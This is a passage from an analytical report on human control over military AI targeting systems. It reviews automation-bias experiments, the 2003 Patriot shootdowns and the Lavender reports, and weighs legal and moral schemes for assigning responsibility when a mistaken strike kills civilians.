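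On paper, almost every approving officer has the authority to refuse. Whether they can use it in practice depends on what happens to those who do. An inspector could ask whether a refusal needs a superior's agreement when an approval does not, and what became of the last few officers who refused. Military training may also make refusal harder. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, found that officer cadets who disobeyed an order had a weaker sense of agency over their action than civilians did, even when they disobeyed to help someone. The study concerned orders from people, so it is only indirect evidence about overruling software.

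Finally, a refusal must have a real chance of changing the outcome. If a rejected target goes back into the queue and the next officer approves it an hour later, the refusal has only delayed the strike. An inspector could follow a sample of rejected targets and count how many the force later attacked without new intelligence.

Few commanders have ever met all these conditions, which is a good reason not to demand perfection. Long before Maven, generals approved plans from staff summaries they could not check, but they could ask the major who wrote a summary what it was based on. A fair test is therefore whether the officer can now find out more or less before deciding than under the process the software replaced.

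### Meaningful human control and the terms people confuse with it

A weapon has a "human in the loop" if a person must act before it engages, regardless of what that person knows or how long they have to decide. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human in the loop, since people can exercise that judgment earlier, when they choose where and when to launch the weapon.

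Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the international debate in 2013. Supporters wanted a phrase that token approval would not satisfy, but it has no agreed legal definition. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, notes that people often use it interchangeably with "appropriate human judgement" and that how to measure either is unclear. Britain's Ministry of Defence has combined the two ideas, calling for meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement".

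The best-known theoretical account of meaningful human control is a 2018 paper by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. It sets two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If its users have reason to spare hospitals, its behaviour must change when the building in front of it is a hospital. Under the "tracing" condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

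Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles over empty sea could meet both if it reliably distinguishes missiles from airliners and the captain who switched it on knows its limits. The strike on the clinic had a human in the loop but failed the tracking condition, because the ranking was based on a three-year-old file rather than the building's current use. It is less clear whether the strike met the tracing condition. The officer's name was on the approval, but the officer had never learned how the rankings worked and so may not have been in a position to understand them.

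The theory is useful because it widens the search for the person in control. If a commander decided in advance which sources the software would use and what level of confidence it had to reach, an inspector should examine that commander's information and authority as well as the approving officer's. But tracking depends on which reasons count as relevant. If a commander was willing to kill many bystanders, a system that acted on that willingness would still track the commander's reasons. The law of war excludes some such reasons but leaves a good deal to judgment. Tracing also sets a fairly low bar, since it requires that someone be in a position to understand the system, not that anyone actually does. The practical conditions of information, time, competence, authority and effect are easier to use in an inspection.

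### What people do when a machine disagrees

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) asked participants to imagine flying an armed drone and showed them photographs of drone damage and of civilians, including children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, some marked with an enemy symbol and others with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but its advice was actually random.

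The first experiment used 135 students in a laboratory and the second 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first and 67.3 percent in the second. They reversed the decision about killing at similar rates, 61.9 and 66.7 percent. Accuracy started at 72.1 percent in the laboratory and fell to 53.8 percent when the robot disagreed. Online it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent, which is worse than chance. A humanlike appearance made little difference, and a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box still changed people's minds 65.1 percent of the time.

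The direction of the changes is a little more reassuring. Participants were less willing to reclassify a civilian as an enemy on the robot's advice than to reclassify an enemy as a civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to hold back.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal publication 2024) reports a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Horowitz is the former official who worked on the 2023 directive. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then identified the aircraft, rightly or wrongly at random, and participants could change their answer.

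People with some background in AI switched most often after AI advice, at an estimated rate of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in the technology, as the researchers had predicted. People who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 percent for people with a perfect practice score. These rates are not comparable with Holbrook's, because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant, and they count switches from wrong to right as well as the reverse.

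*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same aircraft task in May 2025. The analysis covered the easier rounds in which an AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and civilians in 9.0 percent. These rates somewhat understate the problem because they include many rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the modelled rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

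Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, with cadets rejecting correct advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. Some of them may have been sure of their own answer, but the result counts against the idea that people automatically obey machines. Rejecting a machine's correct advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues note that when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and the crew overrode it.

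The researchers think West Point's training probably explains the cadets' better judgment, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, with 77 percent correct during practice against 52 percent for the civilians, although the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians had also taken the survey three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still in testing. The researchers count this as good calibration, which it would be if the label were true. But in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were trusting an assurance they could not check. Officers in a headquarters do the same when told that a system has passed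 its tests.

### Serving officers, and the distance from a laboratory to a war

There is less evidence on people who already hold command than on cadets. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw many of their generals and admirals. Each officer rated nine invented scenarios in which the Army used a new AI system whose precision, autonomy, civilian toll and other features varied at random. On a scale from zero to one, average trust was 0.68 when people and the system shared control and 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous. One officer wrote, "I distrust autonomous systems that lack human oversight." Trust fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes, and rose when international rules governed the technology.

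Lushenko's results are good evidence that senior officers do not want to hand decisions to machines. But because Lushenko measured what officers said they trusted and not what they relied on, the results are weak evidence of how officers would behave with a recommendation on the screen and a superior waiting. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, none of the participants advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. That finding has a similar limit, because people who defer to a machine seldom describe themselves as doing so.

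An experiment described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) more directly tested the decision to approve a strike. Participants were more willing to approve one when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if many bystanders might die. Giving participants more detail eliminated this difference. The researchers found no automation bias, and they warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single study.

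Much of the apparent contradiction between these results may come from whether participants could check the advice. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed, people could compare the aircraft with a guide and see who was right. In Holbrook's experiments, participants had only a fading memory of a symbol they had seen for two-thirds of a second. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started out more confident, at about 66 on a scale of 100, than those who changed it, at about 50. People rely on a machine when they have little other information. An officer who sees a building, a score and an approve button, but not the file behind the score, is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

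The percentages do not apply to war. Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for studies with trained personnel. Students in a laboratory have not usually been awake for twenty hours, and they have no friend in the unit that asked for the strike. Researchers can make the software more realistic, as *Black Box Warfare* (2026) did with a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting, but they cannot reproduce the danger or the pressure from superiors.

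Some of these differences suggest that reviewers would make fewer errors in war than in the laboratory, and others suggest they would make more. Trained officers working in teams should catch errors that a lone student misses. But a fielded system is presumably right far more often than a random one, and a research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with an erratic one. After two hundred good recommendations, an officer has little reason to expect that the next target is a clinic. Reviewers in war may also never learn which of their approvals were mistakes, so Holbrook's experiments may have been realistic in giving participants no feedback on their accuracy.

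### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery had received no reply to its electronic query asking whether the aircraft was friendly. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

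Accounts differ on how much time the crew that fired on the Tornado had. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group cited earlier on the Senate draft, puts it at less than ten seconds from detection to impact. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its own inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Even a minute would have been of limited use because, according to the same summary, the crew's training had concentrated on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but the display indicated a threat and little in their training would have led them to doubt it.

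The second shootdown is more instructive because the Army had already tried to restore human control. After the Tornado was shot down, batteries kept their launchers on standby so that nobody could fire without a deliberate human step. When a possible missile appeared, the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, but the system was in automatic mode and it fired. ARI takes this account from John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the US Army and who wrote that the director either did not know what the order would do or forgot in the heat of the moment. The safeguard worked as written, since a person took the required step, but that person did not understand that the step was a decision to fire.

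Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a mixture of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings. Patriot is an old, rule-based system that defends against very fast targets, so the accidents are weak evidence of how modern AI will fail. They do show that a military can add a human step in response to a disaster without a person actually making the decision.

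### Lavender and the twenty seconds

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a system the Israeli military had used in Gaza. Intelligence officers who spoke anonymously said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They described spending about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, treats this as a clear example of oversight in name only, because nobody examined or understood how the system had classified the person.

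The Israeli military rejected this description, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said its directives require analysts to check independently that each target meets the legal criteria. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the original reports. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the claim about operators having only seconds was "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

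Several officers' descriptions of their own work deserve weight, even though the officers are anonymous. The military's reply is weaker on this point than it first seems, because a directive requiring independent checks does not show that analysts made them. But twenty seconds could be a final look at a name that someone else had already examined for an hour, in which case we could infer very little from the figure. Outsiders cannot settle this without the approval records.

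The disagreement also affects what kind of failure this would have been. If commanders decided that a certain error rate was acceptable and told officers to approve the names that met it, the officers were following a policy, not showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make the general point that when procedures tell people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the cause is senior decisions and not an operator's psychology. Training junior officers to be more sceptical would do little to fix it. In that case, the people who set the threshold had real control, and anyone assigning blame would have to start with them.

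### How much time there is for each target

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war with Iran, wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes this remark and notes that an Army team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003. Both of the admiral's claims can be true, but their implications for human control depend on whether commanders use the saved time to check targets or to attack more of them.

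The average time available to review each target is the number of reviewers, multiplied by the minutes each one works, divided by the number of targets. Suppose a headquarters has ten reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift, and 1,000 targets to approve, about the number that American forces reportedly attacked on the first day of the war with Iran. The reviewers have 7,200 minutes in total, or 7.2 minutes for each target. If two people must check each target separately, each has 3.6 minutes.

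Seven minutes may be enough to confirm that a known radar site is still a radar site. It is probably too little for an apartment building, where somebody should find out who lives there and how recent the information is. But seven minutes is an average, so reviewers can spend less time on simple targets and more on difficult ones. If 900 of the targets are simple and take two minutes each, the reviewers will have 54 minutes for each of the other 100. If every target needed half an hour, ten reviewers could clear only 240 in a shift, and the headquarters would need 42 reviewers to clear all 1,000.

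At 20 seconds each, one reviewer clears 180 targets an hour. At the error rate Abraham's sources described, about 18 of those would be wrong, and checking only that the target was a man would catch few of them. One reviewer would finish all 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. Ten would finish in 33 minutes, with more than 11 hours of their shift left. A headquarters with ten reviewers that approved each target in 20 seconds therefore could not blame the workload. Either nobody expected a longer check, or the reviewers had no other information to check.

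Staffing figures alone, without any logs, can therefore show an inspector that reviewers had too little time for a good review to be possible, although they cannot show that a review was good. If the number of targets rises tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, the average time for each target falls by 90 percent, regardless of the policy on human judgment.

### A five-second minimum

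ARI has proposed that Congress put a time limit of this kind into law. A person would have at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The law would exclude defensive systems that must respond without delay. ARI derives the figure from research on how quickly people grasp a situation, including a driving study and a Canadian study of aids for telling friend from foe. It concludes that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimally useful understanding of a situation, and that the benefit of extra time tapers off after about seven.

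The driving study gives weaker support than that summary suggests. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants got no better at placing the cars after 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgment of speed was still improving at 20 seconds, the longest clip. Placing cars on a road is also much easier than deciding whether a man with a shovel is burying a bomb. ARI also argues in its own paper that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it, so the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless. Five seconds is well within that range.

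ARI calls the five-second minimum a precondition, without which training and good screen design cannot work, and does not claim that it guarantees real oversight. It pairs the rule with certification of AI systems before the Department buys them. On those terms the proposal has real merits. Software can enforce a delay and a tester with a stopwatch can confirm it, neither of which is possible for "appropriate" judgment. Designers would have to build a point at which a person can stop the weapon. A commander who wanted to remove that point would have to request a waiver, which would leave a record. At present, the burden usually falls on whoever wants to keep a person involved.

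The exceptions remove much of this in the cases that matter most. Patriot, ARI's main historical example, would probably qualify for exclusion because it defends against fast missiles. ARI considers jammed communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but the operator of a drone that has lost its radio link gets no time at all, let alone five seconds. Forces that fight under heavy jamming would need waivers constantly, and Congress would soon ignore the notices.

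The proposal would also need to specify what happens when the five seconds run out. ARI wants a human decision to be the default, which suggests that the weapon must wait for approval. If Congress wrote only a delay into law, the weapon could fire unless someone objected in time, and an operator who had looked away would count as having consented. If 20 drones in a swarm each found a target at the same moment and their delays ran simultaneously, one operator would have a quarter of a second for each target. To give every target its own five seconds, the law would have to require the delays to run one after another, and the last drone would wait 100 seconds.

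Above all, the five-second minimum would not apply when Maven proposes a building and an officer approves it, because that is not an autonomous engagement. Even if Congress extended the rule to such approvals, the officer who spent eight seconds reviewing the clinic would comply, and so would the 20-second reviews described in the Lavender reports. A unit might also start to treat five seconds as the approved length of a review.

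Holbrook's experiments suggest that extra time alone can achieve little. Participants could look at the image for as long as they wanted before deciding, and they committed to an answer before the robot spoke. Most still deferred to it when it disagreed, because looking longer at an image without its symbol could not tell them what the symbol had been. Congress could help the approving officer more by requiring the system to show the age and source of its intelligence, and by limiting how many targets a headquarters may approve for each reviewer on duty.

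## Assigning responsibility to named people

Showing officers the age of a file and capping their workload should prevent some mistaken strikes. When one still happens, people will ask who is responsible, and governments tend to answer in general terms. The UK Government says in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* that accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". The US Department of Defense points to the operator and the chain of command. Neither answer identifies a specific person, and an officer can be responsible for a strike in one sense but not in another.

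### What "responsible" can mean

A person deserves moral blame for a harm if they contributed to it, could have acted otherwise, and knew what they were doing or ought to have known. An officer who did not know that a building was a clinic may still deserve blame if they could have found out with one phone call.

To establish criminal liability, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt both a forbidden act or omission and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, sets a high bar for war crimes by ordinarily requiring intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the American strike on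 the Iranian school was a potential war crime. To convict anyone, a prosecutor would still have to show what that person knew.

The United States has not joined the court and tries its own troops under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which includes offences of negligence. Culpable negligence can be enough for involuntary manslaughter, and ordinary neglect can be enough for dereliction of duty. An officer who meant no harm can therefore still be guilty of a crime. But dereliction is a much less serious offence than a war crime, and the prosecutor must identify a duty that the officer neglected.

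Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for the crimes of subordinates if the superior had effective control over those subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Soldiers also use the phrase for the custom that a captain answers for everything that happens aboard ship, but the legal doctrine is much narrower. It applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which software can't do and an analyst who makes an honest mistake usually hasn't done.

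Administrative discipline is far easier to impose than criminal punishment. A superior who has lost confidence in an officer can issue a reprimand, take away a command or block a promotion without proving a crime. That makes discipline the most likely consequence of a careless strike, but the superior may have helped to cause the error and may prefer not to pursue it.

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, so nobody has to find a guilty individual. The state owes reparation for a breach, though normally to another state and not to the people it injured. If its forces hit a clinic by mistake after taking every feasible precaution, there may be no breach and so no reparation.

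Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that using AI in value judgments could open a gap between legal and moral responsibility. The two have never coincided completely, but the worry about AI is that cases in which no one bears either will become common.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case for this worry in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow was writing about future weapons with enough autonomy to choose targets in ways their users could not foresee. The argument runs roughly as follows:

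1. An army may use a weapon only if it would be fair to hold somebody responsible for the deaths the weapon causes.
2. The candidates are the weapon's designers, the commander who ordered its use and the weapon itself.
3. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its designers could neither predict nor control, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for those choices, provided they were open about its limits.
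4. The commander's orders do not determine those choices either, so it would be unfair to hold the commander responsible.
5. Nobody can punish a machine, because it cannot suffer, so it makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
6. An army may therefore not use such a weapon.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control everything they do but are too young to bear full responsibility.

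Many soldiers would reject premise 4. An artillery commander who fires near a village knows that some shells fall short, and accepts responsibility for that risk by firing. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought it worked for shells but not for a weapon that picks its own targets, because the commander would be taking the blame for choices the commander did not make.

The reply is better than Sparrow allowed, because the commander does choose the risk. Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target once in a hundred attacks. Releasing it over a crowded market is reckless in a way that releasing it over an empty ridge is not, even though the commander can't predict in either case which attack will go wrong. If the commander took a reasonable risk and the weapon killed a shepherd, perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same is true of an artillery shell, and few people think armies must give up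 artillery. Premise 1 is therefore too strong. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, makes the related argument that the main moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that governments have a duty to regulate its design accordingly.

However, a commander can only accept a risk that somebody has measured and described honestly. If a tester or manufacturer overstated the weapon's accuracy, they bear much of the responsibility. If nobody measured it, the commander is to blame for using the weapon without knowing how accurate it was. Sparrow's gap remains where honest testing could not have found the fault. Zampaglione and colleagues describe one possible source of such faults, "emergent behaviour", in which the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody programmed and the system sends a weapon inaccurate targeting data.

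Another reply is that the gap is in enforcement, because the law already covers commanders who recklessly use unreliable weapons but governments rarely prosecute their own officers. This is probably right about most of the strikes that people worry about today. Cole and Wilkinson describe a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. People still launched it, and if they knew it could not tell civilians from soldiers, they are clearly to blame, even though their government is unlikely to put them on trial. If the drone had passed demanding tests and then failed in a way nobody could have expected, the case would be closer to Sparrow's.

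Sparrow's argument does not apply to the hypothetical clinic strike in the earlier sections, because a human approved it. The strike can still leave nobody to blame, since each person involved knew too little to be guilty of anything serious. The software wasn't especially autonomous, so banning autonomous weapons, as Sparrow's conclusion suggests, would not prevent this.

### The person nearest the controls

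In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that somebody usually takes the blame after accidents with automated systems, often the wrong person, whereas Sparrow feared that nobody would. Her term compares the human operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the institutions behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

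One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost coolant. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light in the control room had gone out, but the light only showed whether the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts focused on operator error, but the people who designed the panel had made the operators' mistakes likely.

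A naval accident shows both the force and the limits of assigning responsibility to named people. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which console was steering the ship. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the design of the touch-screen controls had made such errors more likely, and that the main cause was poor Navy oversight, which had left the crew badly trained. By then the captain and a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the console had pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy also removed the admiral in charge of the fleet. It therefore held people responsible at several levels of the chain of command, but not the people who had designed, bought and accepted the console.

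A rule that requires a human in every decision can itself turn people into crumple zones, who take the blame for a system's failures, because it puts a person's name on each approval even when that person's control is only nominal. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a collection for the Australian Army, editors Assaad, Dorsey and Renic ask whether armies can realistically keep operators as something more than "morally inert actioning devices". If they can't, naming the operator makes the system look accountable and treats the operator unfairly. A fair scheme has to name the people who had control, many of whom will have made their decisions months before the strike.

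### Schiff's designated commander

Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act, a U.S. Senate bill on human authority in lethal operations, contains the most concrete American proposal for naming a responsible person. The bill would require the Secretary of Defense to ensure that a "designated commander" is accountable, under military and international law, for each engagement or class of engagements with a covered weapon, however much AI contributed to finding, choosing or attacking the target. The commander would also have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

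This would prevent any commander from using the excuse that the machine made the choice. It should also mean that someone names the commander before the attack, since an officer cannot control an attack that has already happened.

The bill's definition of the designated commander is a problem. It names the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. In the United States, operational command runs from the President through the Secretary of Defense to a combatant commander, usually a four-star officer in charge of a region. Because the President and the Secretary are civilians, the bill, read literally, would have made Admiral Brad Cooper, the combatant commander for the Middle East, the designated commander for practically every covered American engagement in the war with Iran. The word "administrative"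 adds confusion because administrative authority runs through the separate armed services, where a senior officer might also qualify.

At that campaign's pace of a new target about every three minutes, no admiral could exercise judgment over each one. The phrase "class of engagements" in the bill is presumably meant to address this by letting a commander take responsibility for, say, all attacks on mobile missile launchers. That is a sensible way to run a war, but it means the commander decides on a type of target and never sees the individual targets.

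A good argument for naming someone so senior is that the combatant commander influences how many targets the force attacks each day, how many people check them, and how much error is tolerable. Unlike a captain at a screen, the commander can do something if analysts have too little time. The definition therefore picks a suitable person to answer for a pattern of bad strikes, but a poor one to answer for a single bad strike. Representative Don Beyer's House bill, which would name operators as well as commanders, comes much closer to the individual decision. Congress could require one name for the approval and another for the conditions in which the approver worked.

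Naming the commander also has limited legal effect. The HALO Act makes the commander accountable under "applicable" laws, but a war-crimes prosecutor would still have to prove what the commander knew or intended, as those laws require. The bill creates no offence and sets no penalty for individuals. Its toughest consequence applies to equipment. After an initial review, the Secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system that he or she could not certify as compliant. Naming the commander might help a prosecutor prove dereliction, which requires a duty, because the bill creates a duty to exercise "ultimate" judgment. A commander who let software run a campaign without examining its results would have neglected that duty. But a defence lawyer would ask how much judgment the duty requires, which the bill does not define.

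### Britain's distributed responsibility

Britain has tried to assign responsibility for every stage of a system's life instead of concentrating it on one commander. Its policy is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Version 1.1, from November 2024, still seems to be current, since the Ministry does not appear to have published a successor and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, treats it as the version in operation. The Ministry promised a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

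JSP 936 states that the behaviour of an AI system is "not solely the responsibility of the operator". Those who govern a project must identify the people responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome; the policy gives the example of the correctness of the data used in machine learning. They must also state who is ultimately accountable for each agreed use, and check again when the use changes. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the policy expressly covers decision-support tools. As written, it is the best available answer to the moral crumple zone, because it requires projects to identify responsible people well before the operator uses the system.

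Each major defence organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence, to one of the UK Ministry of Defence's top civil servants. By October 2025, 17 organisations had nominated one, according to the Ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). They include the three armed services, the nuclear weapons establishment and the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

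The job carries less responsibility than its title suggests. According to the same report, these officers are not responsible for technical delivery, for assuring individual systems or for deploying them in operations, and their role is "strategic and facilitative". A general in that post answers for whether the Army has a process for assigning responsibility. If a British strike hit a clinic, the general could truthfully say that the process existed and that somebody else had the relevant duty. This division of labour is defensible, since an official who oversees hundreds of projects cannot vouch for every algorithm, but it means the Senior Officer is not the person who answers for a strike.

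Much therefore depends on whether project teams actually name people for data, testing and use. The Ministry described its own implementation as "formative" in 2025, and the cover note to JSP 936 calls the policy "the aiming point or ideal end state". Partnerships also complicate the task. Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training its military AI. A British official responsible for the correctness of that data would be answering for records another army collected under fire.

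Roles in the United States are less settled. In October 2026 Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer define roles and responsibilities in the forum where officials are meant to resolve problems with responsible AI. That officer is already mainly responsible for overseeing responsible AI across the Department.

### What the developers owe

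Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told Small Wars Journal that developers bear responsibility for what their AI systems do, and that their decisions shape outcomes more as systems become more autonomous. Her point is that when operators decide less, more of what happens depends on what the developers built. This reverses Sparrow's third premise, that autonomy weakens the link between designers and deaths because designers cannot predict each choice a system makes.

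A developer usually cannot foresee that a program will recommend a particular clinic on a particular day. But a developer can easily foresee that some files will be old, and decides whether the program gives old files less weight and whether the screen shows their dates. It would be fair to blame the developer for leaving out the date, but not for the missing clinic. The armed forces may share the blame for leaving out the date, because they write specifications, choose settings and accept the finished product.

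US law gives developers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because the law bars such claims when they arise from combat, so the judges did not have to decide whether Aegis was defective.

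Without these protections, any mistaken strike could lead to a lawsuit, so some companies would refuse military work and others would add the cost to their prices. The protections also reflect judges' reluctance to examine decisions made in battle. But a company that faces no lawsuit answers mainly to its customer, which may not want to publicise a fault in a system it chose.

Britain's naming scheme has a similar limit because suppliers are not expected to appoint their own Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide to the Ministry's handbook for AI practitioners. The Ministry can still impose duties by contract, but it now has less time to work them out. Since April 2026 it has routed AI purchases through a three-month fast-track process, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Procurement previously took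 6.5 years on average.

### Making the state pay

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that a state should be liable when its autonomous weapons seriously violate the law of war, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer owes compensation. A later article, *War Torts* (2022), extended the proposal to civilian harm in general, including harm from lawful attacks. Victims would not need to prove what any officer knew. Crootof intended this liability to supplement criminal law.

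States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not anybody was careless. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. But those two states were at peace, and the treaty deals with rare accidents. A state that accepted such liability in war would be agreeing to compensate its enemy's civilians for attacks that the law allows, and would probably have to let somebody else decide the claims.

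Payment might also fail to change how a rich military behaves. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million, about $250,000 per victim, to the families of 248 Iranians who died on the airliner, without admitting legal liability. At the same rate, the 175 deaths that Small Wars Journal reports from the strike on the Iranian school would cost about $44 million. The authorization bill that the Senate committee approved in June totals $1.15 trillion, or about $44 million every twenty minutes over a year. A higher rate would help, as would taking the money from the budget of the unit or programme at fault, where people would notice it. But even if payment deterred little, a family that lost a child would receive something, which a prosecution for dereliction does not guarantee.

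### One strike under every scheme

The clinic strike can test all of these schemes if we add a few more people to the example. A database manager never recorded that the clinic had opened. A vendor's model gave the old file as much weight as a new one, and its display left out the file's date. An analyst with four minutes for each target confirmed that the building matched its file. A colonel approved the strike in eight seconds, and the bombs killed patients and staff.

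| Basis of responsibility | Who answers | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| War-crimes law | Nobody, unless someone suspected that the building was a clinic | Everyone else |
| Command responsibility | Nobody, because no subordinate committed a crime | Everyone |
| Negligence under US military law | The database manager, analyst or colonel, if they neglected a specific duty | The vendor |
| Administrative discipline | Anyone in the armed forces whose superior decides to act | The vendor, and superiors who protect themselves |
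| Present state responsibility | The state, if its forces neglected feasible precautions | Every individual |
| Schiff's designated commander | The combatant commander, if the bill covers the software | The colonel |
| British policy | The people named for data, testing and use | The vendor, except under its contract |
| War torts | The state | Every individual |

The analyst is most at risk of becoming a crumple zone. Her error is recent and specific, and a log would show it under her name. If the unit's procedure told her to consult a second source and she didn't, a prosecutor could call it dereliction. She would answer that four minutes left no time for a second source, and that nothing on the screen suggested she needed one. This is a strong moral defence, and she deserves less blame than whoever set her workload.

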